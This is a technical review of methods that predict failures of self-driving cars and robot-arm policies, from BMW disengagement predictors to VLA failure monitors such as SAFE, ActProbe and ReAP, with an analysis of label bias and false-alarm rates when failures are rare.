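Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and BMW trained their predictors on the takeovers themselves. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used the car's motion and camera images. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* used the paths the car planned, and Kuhn's 2022 thesis combined all three inputs.

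The data came from six months of test drives in BMW prototypes, with a safety driver at the wheel, on city streets and highways near Munich in sun, rain, fog and snow. The researchers extracted 2,549 disengagements and counted each as a failure, whether the driver or the car's safety system triggered it. They kept only the ten seconds before each disengagement because a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in that time, so any earlier the cause of the takeover may still be far ahead. They added an equal number of randomly chosen ten-second sequences of undisturbed driving, bringing the total to just over 14 hours.

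The simplest of the three predictors uses only data on the car's motion. Ten times a second, the car records its speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and rate of turning, so a ten-second sequence contains 100 records of five numbers each. Kuhn cuts each sequence into 71 overlapping windows of 30 records, or three seconds, with each window starting one record after the previous one. Every window gets the label of its sequence, so a window that ends seven seconds before a takeover is labeled a failure, just like one that ends at the takeover.

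Each window goes into two LSTM layers, a type of neural network layer that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps. These layers process the window in both directions, and three further layers reduce the result to a probability of failure. The raw probability fluctuates, for instance when an uneven road disturbs the steering, so Kuhn averages the last 30 outputs, and the system gives a warning if the average is above a threshold.

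Averaging raised the accuracy from 75.9 to 78.2 percent, but it delays warnings. Suppose the raw probability has been 0.1 for some time and suddenly rises to 0.9. The average crosses a threshold of 0.5 only when 16 of the 30 outputs are high, 1.6 seconds after the change. This delay matters little when a problem develops slowly, but it may use up all the warning time when a car cuts in at the last moment.

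The second predictor uses the car's plans as input. Ten times a second, the car plans 30 points to reach over the next three seconds. In undisturbed driving, successive plans mostly overlap. Before a disengagement, they often contradict each other, even while the car is still driving straight. In one recorded case, the car repeatedly planned to change to the left lane without doing so, and the planned turn became sharper each time. It finally planned to stop, and the safety driver took over. Kuhn's measure of how sharply a plan bends averaged about 25 degrees in undisturbed driving and more than 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a disengagement.

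Kuhn takes four black-and-white camera frames, one second apart, and subtracts each frame from the next. This removes most of what has stayed the same and leaves moving objects visible. The three difference images replace the red, green and blue channels of a colour image, so a network already trained on ordinary photographs can process them. The final predictor averages the probabilities from the motion, the plans and the images.

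Because some of the original recordings lacked planned paths, Kuhn added another month of driving for the final comparison, which used 2,624 disengagements.

| Input | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Motion of the car | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Camera images | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The accuracies are averages over the last seven seconds of each sequence. At the earliest point, seven seconds before the disengagement, the combined predictor catches over 86 percent of disengagements, with under 15 percent false positives. The 2020 version, which did not use the planned paths, had a false positive rate of 20 percent. A complete prediction takes about 69 milliseconds, fast enough to make ten a second.

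Kuhn also rebuilt Fridman and colleagues' method for the BMW data, where it reached 56.6 percent accuracy, little better than guessing. Another method, which measures how much five steering networks disagree, reached 63.1 percent. Kuhn points out that neither method learns from recorded failures. The BMW test was also harder for methods that compare steering, because city driving involves many turns that a network cannot predict without knowing the route, and a car can fail to brake for a pedestrian while steering perfectly. The test also excluded the second after the handover. The gap between these methods and one trained on failures therefore shows that failure data help, but it probably exaggerates how much.

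### Failures or difficult places?

The experiment's design set the seven-second lead time. The recordings start ten seconds before the disengagement, and the predictor needs three seconds of data before its first output, so the experiment could not test longer lead times. The predictor performed almost as well at seven seconds as on average, so it might have worked earlier too.

This steady accuracy is a reason for caution, because a predictor that detected failures as they developed should be noticeably less accurate further from the event. Seven seconds before a takeover, a pedestrian who will step into the road may still be standing on the pavement, and a car that will cut in may still be in its own lane. Kuhn accepts that some such events will remain unpredictable. A predictor that catches 86 percent of failures this early has probably learned which kinds of place and traffic tend to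 produce takeovers. The 2020 paper similarly describes the image model as detecting generally challenging situations, such as crowded intersections.

The cars' speeds support the same conclusion. On average, the cars drove considerably faster in undisturbed sequences than in those that ended in a disengagement, and they braked increasingly over the last six seconds or so before a disengagement. The motion-based predictor gave false alarms mainly when the car was slow and missed failures mainly when it was fast, as expected of a model that treats low speed as a sign of failure. The car may have slowed down because it had already detected a problem, in which case the predictor was partly relying on the controller's reaction.

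A warning about a difficult place can still be useful because it gives the driver a reason to look up. But a map of junctions with many past takeovers might give the same warning without a neural network. Researchers could test this by comparing each takeover with an undisturbed drive through the same junction at a similar speed. The BMW experiments used randomly chosen undisturbed sequences instead, so they could not show whether the network had detected a failing car or just a busy street.

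*LaND* (2020) describes a design that would make this separation easier. Its model takes a camera image and a sequence of possible robot actions, and estimates the probability of a disengagement after each action. Two actions considered at the same spot share the same image, so any difference in their predicted risk must come from the actions. A robot could then choose the safer one. Training the model requires assuming that a disengaged robot would have stayed in trouble whatever it did next.

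The way Kuhn divided the data is another possible problem. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 records, so a random split of the windows would have put near-copies in both the training and test sets, as would a random split of Daftry and colleagues' drone video. Kuhn appears to have avoided this by keeping sequences whole. The first test set contained 255 complete sequences that ended in a disengagement and 255 that did not. However, the thesis does not state whether sequences from the same drive, or from the same street on different days, could appear in both sets. Test cars around one city are likely to pass the same roadworks many times. In one of Kuhn's examples, some of the image networks based their correct warning partly on a construction crane, which might indicate roadworks in general or one particular site in Munich.

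The test set is also fairly small, with about 260 failures, so chance could move a catch rate of 86 percent by about four percentage points in either direction. The difference between the predictor that uses the car's motion (78.8 percent) and the one that uses its plans (79.6 percent) is therefore too small to mean much, but the combined predictor's lead over both is probably real.

Half of the test sequences ended in a disengagement, but almost all driving on the road is undisturbed, so a false positive rate of 15 percent there would mean that most alarms were false. The reported accuracy also combines two kinds of disengagement. In the first, the car's safety system switches itself off according to fixed rules, for example when another vehicle is too close or the sensor data are too poor, so predicting it may amount to predicting when the car will break one of its own rules. In the second,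 a human takes over manually, which is more serious because the car would have carried on. Kuhn recommends treating the two separately in future work but doesn't report results for each, so the predictor may be accurate on automatic disengagements and much less accurate on manual ones.

Seven seconds may be enough for a test driver who is already paying attention, but not for a passenger who is reading. Kuhn cites a simulator study by Merat and colleagues in which drivers who had not been watching the road needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control. They recovered faster when they expected the handover. Kuhn suggests that the car itself could use the time to switch to a more cautious driving mode. The predictor could then check whether its estimate of the risk falls.

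All these results are for prototypes from 2022 or earlier, so they do not show how well the same method would predict takeovers in today's cars.

### What a takeover records

Disengagements have several advantages as training labels. They cost almost nothing extra, because test cars need safety drivers anyway. They cover the whole system, including planning errors that comparing sensors would not reveal, and engineers can use them without knowing how the controller works. The driver is also partly independent of the car's sensors, so a takeover can reveal an error that all the sensors share.

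Kuhn makes the stronger claim that any critical case other uncertainty methods overlook will be recorded as a failure. That is true only if the car or the driver notices it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain why this condition is often not met. Sometimes neither the car nor the driver recognises a danger, and only luck prevents an accident. Drivers also sometimes intervene unnecessarily, because they do not trust the car in an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable.

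Zhao and colleagues were objecting to the use of disengagement rates as a measure of safety, but their argument applies to training labels as well. Let r be the chance that a situation x is really dangerous, m the share of dangerous cases in which nobody takes over, and u the share of safe cases in which someone takes over anyway. A predictor that learns perfectly from disengagements then estimates

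P(takeover | x) = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)u.

The predicted risk can be far from r, as two invented situations show. At some roadworks, the real danger is 1 percent. The driver catches every dangerous case but also nervously intervenes in 4 percent of the safe ones, so the predicted risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or about 5 percent. On a road facing a low sun, the real danger is 3 percent, but the glare dazzles both the driver and the camera, and the driver misses 80 percent of the dangerous cases. If the driver makes no unnecessary takeovers, the predicted risk is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.6 percent. The predictor therefore rates the roadworks as about eight times as risky as the glare, although the glare is three times as dangerous.

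More data would not correct this ranking, because a larger fleet with the same drivers would repeat the same errors. The usual test would not reveal the problem either, because its labels come from the same drivers. It would count a warning at the roadworks as correct, and a correct warning in the glare as a false alarm because no driver acted on the danger. In the BMW data, any danger that everyone overlooked could have entered the undisturbed half as an example of success.

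The labels also depend on who is driving and when. Zhao and colleagues expect drivers to become less attentive and more trusting as the car improves, so m would rise as failures become rarer. They also warn that using disengagement rates as a safety indicator encourages companies to reduce disengagements rather than danger. After a takeover, no one can observe what would have happened without it, and Kuhn acknowledges that some of the recorded situations would not have led to a crash. Hecker and colleagues' method does not depend on the driver's decision to intervene and labels every moment of driving, but it counts harmless differences in driving style as failures.

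TUM acknowledges in *New early warning system for self-driving cars* that the predictor depends on situations the fleet has already encountered. Better labelling cannot remove this dependence either. Kuhn reports a similar weakness in a related predictor for image labelling, which did worse than simpler methods on rare objects.

Careful review can remove some unnecessary takeovers from the data. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, did this for remote driving, in which a person steers the car from a control station over a wireless link. They studied 25 trainee remote drivers who covered more than 14,000 kilometres in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car. Using video, they sorted 183 interventions by cause, such as braking too late for a sign or drifting out of the lane. They kept only cases in which the safety driver was right to intervene and the remote driver was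 at fault, excluding technical failures and other road users' mistakes.

The controller in that study was a human, so its results do not show how well an automated car's failures can be predicted. But the method of sorting interventions by cause would transfer easily to automated cars. Engineers could use the labels to train a predictor on late braking alone, or to check whether it catches manual takeovers as well as automatic ones. The review covered only interventions that took place, so it could not find dangers that both the remote driver and the safety driver missed.

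## Which signals best reveal a coming failure?

A failure predictor can read the controller's raw input, its output or its internal activity. In 2016, Daftry and colleagues argued that the input is a better guide to failure than the controller's own confidence. In theory they should be right, because the controller computes its confidence score from the input, so the input must contain all the information in the score. But a predictor has to learn from a limited number of recorded errors, while the controller has often learned from much more data, and its confidence reflects some of that learning. ALERT, the image-based predictor from 2014, often did worse than confidence scores.

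Kuhn compared the two signals on AVOD, an object detector for cars that combines camera images with lidar scans. To test each sensor alone, Kuhn removed the other from AVOD and retrained the network on KITTI. A frame counted as a failure if the overlap between the detected boxes and the true ones was below the training average. By this measure, 21.5 percent of camera images and 27.1 percent of lidar scans were failures.

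The input-only predictor was an image classifier that was given only the photograph, or the lidar scan drawn from above. Its AUROC was 0.88 for the camera and 0.66 for the lidar. The confidence score, averaged over all the objects that the single-sensor detector reported, did clearly better, at 0.96 and 0.83. This is slightly surprising, because the average leaves out every object that the detector missed.

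Adding the input-only predictors to AVOD raises the time per frame from 0.37 to 0.43 seconds, while adding the confidence scores raises it to 1.07 seconds. The confidence scores were slow only because Kuhn needed a separate score for each sensor, which meant running two extra detectors. If the goal is only to tell whether a car's usual detector is failing, that detector's normal run already produces the confidence score.

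The controller's confidence should be the better signal when the controller is well trained and its confidence drops before most of its errors. The input should work better when the controller makes confident errors that recur under conditions visible in the image, such as missing pedestrians in glare. Only the input is available if the prediction has to come before the controller runs. Kuhn adds that a weak controller's failures are easier to learn because they follow clearer patterns, and suggests this is why both methods did better on the camera, the weaker sensor.

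### Shifting weight between two sensors

Kuhn used the predictions to change how much AVOD relies on each sensor. If F₁ and F₂ are the features that the network extracts from the camera and the lidar, and P₁ and P₂ are the predicted chances that each sensor will do well, the combined features are

F = (P₁F₁ + P₂F₂) / (P₁ + P₂).

With P₁ = 0.2 and P₂ = 0.8, the lidar supplies 80 percent of the mixture. Only the ratio matters, so two sensors at 0.1 are weighted equally, just as two at 0.9 are. The method can therefore give more weight to the better sensor, but it has no response when both are failing.

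Averaged over KITTI's three difficulty levels, AVOD's average precision for three-dimensional boxes rose from 60.2 to 63.1 percent with the input-only predictors and to 65.3 percent with confidence scores. Detection improved most for cars, while the input-only version became slightly worse at detecting cyclists. Kuhn attributes this to the lidar getting more weight because it does better overall, even though cyclists are hard to find in its sparse scans.

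The gain was largest on the 171 test scans for which the predictor gave the lidar less than an even chance, where the overlap rose from 57.1 to 66.8 percent. On those scans, the camera alone scored 42.5 percent and the lidar alone 43.3 percent, so neither was much better on average, though one may still have been better in each frame. But part of the gain may come from training the network with varying weights, which could make it more robust regardless of the predictions. Running the same network with shuffled predictions would show how much the predictions contribute.

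### Reading the layers of an object detector

A predictor can read the controller's internal activity, the layers between its input and output. In an image network, early layers respond to edges and fine detail, and later layers respond to objects and whole scenes. A predictor that reads these layers can use what the controller has learned, and it may find traces of an object that the controller failed to detect. Kuhn's predictor for image labelling reused the first half of the network it monitored. It outperformed earlier methods by more than 3 percent and ran five times as fast.

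Layer Feature Attention, the method in *LFA*, uses the activity of four layers in an object detector. It averages each layer's activity over the image into one list of numbers, then converts the four lists to the same length. A small attention network learns how much weight to give each layer and estimates the chance that the detector has missed an object. A frame counts as a failure if at least one labelled vehicle or person has no detection of the right class that overlaps it by half or more.

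The comparison covered two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied set of driving images. One baseline used the detector's confidence scores. The other two used only the last layer's activations, either unchanged or with the weaker ones removed.

| Detector and data | Confidence: AUROC, miss rate | Last layer: AUROC, miss rate | Last layer, trimmed: AUROC, miss rate | Four layers: AUROC, miss rate |
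|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.85, 18% | 0.89, 6% | 0.89, 6% | 0.91, 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.74, 31% | 0.79, 20% | 0.77, 46% | 0.84, 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 0.80, 42% | 0.77, 33% | 0.77, 39% | 0.80, 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.70, 17% | 0.70, 4% | 0.70, 7% | 0.72, 3% |

The predictor that read four layers had the highest AUROC in every row, though on BDD100K it barely beat plain confidence. Miss rates varied much more, but they depend on the threshold each method used. With DETR on KITTI, the four-layer predictor missed 21 percent of the failures, while the last-layer predictors missed only 6 percent. The reported F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of warnings that are correct, imply that about 98 percent of the four-layer predictor's warnings were correct, against 96 percent for the plain last-layer predictor. The four-layer predictor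 gave fewer warnings, and a lower threshold would have caught more failures.

*LFA* attributes this reversal to the detector being so accurate that there were few failures, but failures appear to have been common. If the F1 scores refer to failures, the last-layer predictor could have both an F1 of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.89 only if at least about 60 percent of the frames were failures.

The useful layers also differed between datasets. With Faster R-CNN, the second layer got half the weight on KITTI, while the third got two thirds on BDD100K. Some apparent false alarms were labeling errors. In one, the detector had correctly found distant cars that the human annotators had left out, so the frame was labeled error-free.

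### A running risk score for robot arms

A vision-language-action policy is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. One policy can attempt many tasks, but its success rate falls from as high as 80 to 90 percent to between 30 and 60 percent on tasks that were not in its training data. *SAFE* (2025) describes a single failure predictor for all of a policy's tasks, because collecting failures for every new task would be impractical.

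The robot first attempts a range of tasks, and each rollout gets one label, success or failure. Nobody has to mark the moment when a failure began. At every step t, the software also saves eₜ, the activity of the policy's last layer just before the policy turns it into a movement. A small network g then converts each eₜ into a number, a function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the running total is the risk score:

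sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

Training raises this running total throughout failed rollouts and lowers it throughout successful ones. A second version replaces the total with an LSTM, the type of network Kuhn used for the motion of BMW's cars.

Because the total can only grow, a fixed threshold would eventually flag any long rollout. The threshold therefore changes with time. Engineers run the predictor on a separate set of successful rollouts, calculate the average score μₜ at each step, and add a margin hₜ:

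δₜ = μₜ + hₜ.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the margin so that at most a chosen share α of new successful rollouts ever cross the threshold. This guarantee holds only if the new rollouts are like those used to set the margin.

For example, suppose successful rollouts add 0.1 to the score at each step and the margin is 2. At step 40, a normal rollout has a score of 4 and the threshold is 6. The robot then drops a pot, and the score starts to rise by 0.6 per step. At step 45 it reaches 7, above the threshold of 6.5, and the alarm sounds five steps after the drop.

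The simulated tests ran three vision-language-action policies (OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks, with three tasks held out as new. They also ran π0 on SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates real robot recordings. The table gives the average AUROC of a strong method for each main kind of signal.

| Signal | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen movements | 0.56 | 0.62 |
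| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distance from earlier rollouts' internal activity | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, running total | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The first row covers only OpenVLA and π0-FAST, but SAFE also did far better on those two, with 0.81 and 0.77. So confidence, the best signal for Kuhn's object detector, was close to guessing for a robot arm. A likely reason is that a detector's confidence is about whether an object is there, which the failure criterion also checks, while a policy's confidence is about the next movement and the criterion is whether the whole task succeeds. A policy can have high confidence in closing the gripper when there is nothing to grip. It can also have low confidence in passing a cup on the left or on the right when both would work.

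A two-dimensional plot of π0-FAST's internal activity also supports using that activity as a signal, because failed rollouts from different tasks gathered in the same region. However, one failed rollout stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, so the activity apparently reflected that failure only once it had happened.

### Reading only the movements

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise SAFE in *ActProbe*, giving an example in which it raises no alarm until the robot has failed. They also argue that internal activity mixes the appearance of the scene with the behaviour of the policy, so a small network can learn what the training tasks look like instead of what failure looks like.

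ActProbe predicts failures from the movements that the policy sends to the robot. Many policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so two successive plans partly cover the same moments. ActProbe's first signal is the mean squared difference between the plans where they overlap. If the old plan moves the arm forward by 1 centimetre in each of the next four steps, and the new one moves it by 1, 1, −1 and −1, the squared differences are 0, 0, 4 and 4, with a mean of 2. Kuhn's predictor for BMW similarly checked for contradictions between a car's successive planned paths. ActProbe's second signal is the overall size of the planned movements, because large corrections often come before a failure.

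Huang and colleagues measured early warning using only the first quarter of each rollout. They tested four policies on LIBERO-10 and on RoboCasa, a simulated household. ActProbe's average AUROC on new tasks was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for the running-total version of SAFE.

Besides the movements, ActProbe receives the elapsed time and an encoded description of the task, and the description contributed to this advantage. In a test with the GR00T policy on five kinds of household task, ActProbe's average AUROC was 0.77 with the description and 0.67 without it, while SAFE's was 0.66. When ActProbe was given a description from an unrelated kind of task, its AUROC on making coffee fell to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. A predictor may use the description to judge how hard the task is, much as the BMW predictor may have learned to recognise difficult junctions.

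On a real humanoid robot with two new picking tasks, ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 attempts, SAFE in 5 and a third method in 1. A predictor was right if it warned of a failure or gave no warning during a success. ActProbe did best of the three, but one of two fixed rules, always warning or never warning, would have been right in at least 12 attempts. ActProbe was more useful in simulation, where it ended attempts it predicted would fail while GR00T was practising a task. With it, GR00T reached the same success rate with about a third of the practice.

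### Measuring warnings against the moment of failure

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on when the robot fails. A warning in the first quarter of a rollout, for example, is too late if the robot has already knocked over a glass. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore measured warnings against the time of each failure. They recorded 3,180 rollouts of π0.5 and GR00T and had Gemini, a Google model, watch the videos and mark when each failure became apparent. If there was no obvious mistake, Gemini marked when a human operator would have taken over.

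Their own predictor, VLA-TuG, reads a middle or late layer of the policy, depending on the model. Each method's score is the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false positive rates from 0 to 40 percent. A method that guessed at the start of each rollout would score 20 percent. The results below are for new tasks, including some from LIBERO-X. This larger benchmark's hardest test leaves out a whole skill, such as stacking.

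| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE, LSTM version | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 47.9% | 34.9% | 26.7% |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 47.4% | 51.2% | 30.1% |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 40.2% | 40.4% | 22.7% |
| LIBERO-X, new combination of familiar parts | 47.0% | 41.2% | 13.9% |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 39.0% | 30.1% | 13.6% |
| Real robot | 25.8% | 25.1% | not tested |

ActProbe did worse than SAFE in every simulated test, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. The two teams used different measures, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Each team had to set up the other methods itself, and each found its own method best overall, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than either team's results. There may also be no single best signal. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) used detectors that need no failure data and found that internal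 activity and contradictory plans reveal different failures.

VLA-TuG's largest lead over SAFE was on LIBERO-10 with π0.5. Among the LIBERO-X tests, its lead was largest when the skill was new. On the real robot, both methods were only slightly better than guessing.

Podolinsky and colleagues also set the threshold differently from SAFE, whose method limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. Their method looks for a threshold that, with 90 percent confidence, keeps the false positive rate at or below α and catches at least a share β of failures in time. If no threshold meets both conditions, the method returns none. On LIBERO-X, it returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. In all the other runs, both conditions held on the training tasks. On new tasks, where the guarantee does not apply, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86 percent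 of those runs, and the minimum for failures caught held in 57 to 90 percent.

A simpler method, which always gives a threshold, met its false alarm limit on new tasks in at most 21 percent of runs. The comparison somewhat favors VLA-TuG, because its percentages exclude the runs in which it declined to give a threshold, and those were probably the hardest. Still, engineers would rather learn before deployment than after it that a predictor cannot meet their target.

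### When does a failed rollout start to fail?

SAFE gives every step of a failed rollout the same label. If a robot picks up a carrot perfectly and then drops it beside the bowl, the grasp is labeled a failure too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the failing part without anyone marking it.

Their training has two rules. The first requires at least one moment in a failed rollout to have a higher risk score, by a set margin, than every moment in a successful one. The second takes the point where the failed rollout's score jumps most as the start of the failure, and requires the average score to be higher after that point than before it.

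Suppose a failed rollout scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. Their highest scores differ by 0.5, so with a margin of 1, training keeps pushing them apart. The failed rollout's biggest jump is at the fourth step. Its scores average 0.70 from that step on and 0.13 before it, a difference of 0.57, which already satisfies a margin of 0.5 for the second rule.

Park and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. On new LIBERO-10 tasks, their predictor scored 83 percent with OpenVLA and 89 percent with π0, compared with 78 and 80 percent for the running-total version of SAFE. When they gave every step the same label and changed nothing else, accuracy over all tasks fell by about 19 points for both policies. On a real robot arm running π0.5, the predictor scored 91 percent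 on new cube tasks and 97 percent on new kitchen tasks, compared with 80 and 88 percent for SAFE. SAFE was slightly ahead on the cube tasks seen in training, with 99 percent.

The alarms came near the start of the failure, so the method mostly recognises failures as they begin. VLA-TuG instead trains on the steps leading up to a failure, treating them as signs of danger. It discards everything afterwards, because a predictor trained on later steps, such as those showing a dropped carrot, learns to recognise failures that have already happened. Hide-and-Seek pushes the score down on the steps before a failure.

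The right choice depends on whether the early steps contain any warning. If the robot holds the carrot firmly and then misjudges the position of the bowl, marking the grasp as dangerous only adds noise. If the grip was slightly off from the start, pushing the score down teaches the predictor to ignore a useful clue. Podolinsky and colleagues found that their choice gave the best early detection on LIBERO-X, while Park and colleagues found theirs gave higher accuracy. These results are compatible because a robot that must stop before a failure needs a different predictor from one that only has to notice it quickly.

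### Features with names

A risk score doesn't explain why an alarm was raised. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called MIND that gives a reason. MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each pattern of the robot policy's internal activity from a few of its many learned features. The researchers gave a feature a name, such as "gripper near bowl", if it was active almost only when that description was true. They kept the name only if this also held in rollouts they had not used to choose it.

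For each named feature, MIND tracks whether it is active, how much it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. The risk score is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it is possible to calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to an alarm. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the policy is about to close the gripper too early. MIND's diagnoses are still unreliable. It identified the right failure type for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures in simulation.

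In simulation with π0.5, MIND detected failures with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that read all the activity of the same layers. MIND caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 3 percent of successes, while the other monitor caught 95 percent and raised false alarms in 6 percent. MIND's median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25 for the other monitor. With OpenVLA, the best version gave only 7 to 21 percent of its alarms before the failure. The near-perfect scores therefore mainly measure how well MIND recognises failures that have already started.

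The results on a physical robot arm were much weaker. MIND's main version had an AUROC of 0.70 on the task of placing a pot and its lid on a stove, and 0.60 on stacking cups. Both figures were uncertain enough to be consistent with guessing. The best version reached 0.84 and 0.70. On the stove task, it caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. It typically detected failures two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, but the operator usually stopped it about two seconds after something went wrong, so these alarms came at around the moment of failure.

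Ahmed and colleagues blame the short recordings. Because the operator stepped in quickly to protect the robot, only 9 to 14 percent of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65 percent for OpenVLA in simulation. They argue that more attempts would not have helped, because a monitor trained on equally few OpenVLA rollouts still reached a median AUROC between 0.86 and 1.00. That shows a few failures can be enough in a simulator, but failures on a real robot may vary more. On the cup task, the monitor detected every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first, because those that failed on the first ended before they reached any state it had learned to recognise.

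### Predicting a failure before the robot moves

The camera image can be the same whether a robot arm above a cup is about to grasp it or knock it over. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one model to recognise failures and another to predict them. The first, the detector, estimates risk from the current camera image. Its training target is 0 throughout a successful rollout and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.

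The second model takes the detector's internal description of the current image and the policy's proposed movements, and forecasts what the description will be after those movements. The detector's final stage turns this forecast into a risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the forecast risk crosses its threshold. LaND, the mobile-robot system from 2020, similarly estimated the risk of a disengagement for each possible action.

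Liu and colleagues scored accuracy and timing together. A method gets 1 − t/T for each failure it catches, where t is the time of the alarm and T is the length of the rollout, so an alarm 40 percent of the way through gets 0.6. The final score is the average of the mean credit over all failures and the share of successes without a false alarm. A method that never warns scores 0.5, as does one that warns at the start of every rollout. They tested methods on LIBERO-10 and on eight tasks per policy from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots.

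| Policy and tasks | Current image | Forecast | Both | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.671 | 0.683 | 0.701 | 0.622 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.780 | 0.758 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0.689 | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.667 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.626 | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.578 |

Combining the forecast with the current image worked best in all four tests. But the forecast alone beat the image alone by at most 0.014, so most of the useful information was already visible in the image, before the model used the proposed movements.

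Other tests make the movements seem more important. When the researchers gave the OpenVLA forecaster movements from another rollout of the same task, its score fell from 0.683 to 0.618. When they retrained it with all movements set to zero, it fell to 0.520. This last result probably overstates the movements' importance, because a forecaster without them could predict that nothing will change, which should score about as well as the current image, 0.671. A score near 0.5 suggests a problem with its training or its threshold.

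ReAP's forecast adds 14 milliseconds to the 67 that π0.5 takes to plan its movements, so a robot could check each plan before carrying it out. On a real robot running π0.5, ReAP had the highest score for stacking plates (0.818) and picking up cubes (0.718), but SAFE scored higher than ReAP on folding cloth (0.624 to 0.603). The robot kept going when an alarm went off, so these tests did not measure how many failures stopping in time would have prevented.

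## When is a warning worth acting on if failures are rare?

Kuhn's combined predictor for BMW's test cars caught about 86 percent of disengagements, with a false positive rate of about 15 percent. To see what those rates would mean on the road, suppose a car with this predictor fails once an hour, and count each ten-second window of driving as one case.

An hour has 360 windows. One of them ends in a failure, and the predictor warns of it with a probability of 0.86. In the other 359 windows it gives 0.15 × 359 ≈ 54 false alarms. The share of warnings that are correct is therefore

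0.86 / (0.86 + 53.85) ≈ 1.6 percent.

If the share of failures caught stayed the same, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.86/359, or about 0.24 percent, for correct warnings to be as common as false ones.

The figure of 54 false alarms assumes that each window is counted separately. The predictor gives ten outputs a second, and neighbouring outputs at the same busy junction will mostly agree, so a driver might experience fewer, longer alarms. Either way, the warning would be on about 15 percent of the time, or nine minutes in every hour.

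The failure rate is also an assumption, though not an arbitrary one. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) reports that Comma AI, which makes the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, claimed one disengagement per hour in 2018. In the paper's own simulations of OpenPilot, the car came within a tenth of a second of a collision in roughly 1 of every 10,000 ten-second drives. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a rate of 76 disengagements per million miles for the best manufacturer in California in 2019, or one in about 440 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour.

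| Assumed failure rate | Windows per failure | False alarms per correct warning | False positive rate needed for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disengagement an hour | 360 | 63 | 0.24% |
| OpenPilot near-collisions in simulation | 10,000 | 1,700 | 0.009% |
| Lowest California disengagement rate, 2019 | 158,000 | 27,500 | 0.0005% |

The rows count different kinds of failure, and nobody has tested the BMW predictor on the last two. The table only shows how quickly the same error rates become unusable as failures get rarer.

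Waiting for repeated warnings may not reduce false alarms by much, because a junction that looks dangerous in one window will probably look dangerous in the next. If false alarms in neighbouring windows were independent, requiring two in a row would cut the false positive rate from 15 to 2.25 percent, and requiring three would cut it to 0.34 percent. Three windows also take 30 seconds, and the predictor was tested with a lead time of only seven seconds.

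Some recent work reports false alarms per minute, which is easier to interpret. In *Gating Before Commitment* (2026), a driving monitor triggered falsely nine times in just under six minutes of ordinary city driving. A version that could abstain triggered twice, or 0.34 times a minute (about 20 an hour), though two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. On highway recordings from outside the monitor's intended conditions, the latest version triggered 7.5 times a minute.

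### Correcting for balanced training data

Training on equal numbers of failures and successes also inflates the predictor's scores. In such data, the odds of failure before anyone looks at the input are 1 to 1. On the road, in the running example, they are 1 to 359. If b is the true share of failures, q is their share in the training data and s is the score, the corrected probability p follows from

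p/(1 − p) = s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b) × (1 − q)/q.

With balanced data, the last factor is 1. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 359, and the probability of failure is about 2.4 percent. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a 0.28 percent probability of failure, and an even chance of failure requires a score of 0.997.

This correction leaves the ranking of the windows unchanged, so it removes no false alarms. It also assumes that failures and successes look the same on the road as in the training data and that only their proportions differ. That is plausible for BMW's fleet, because Kuhn drew the undisturbed sequences at random from the fleet's recorded drives.

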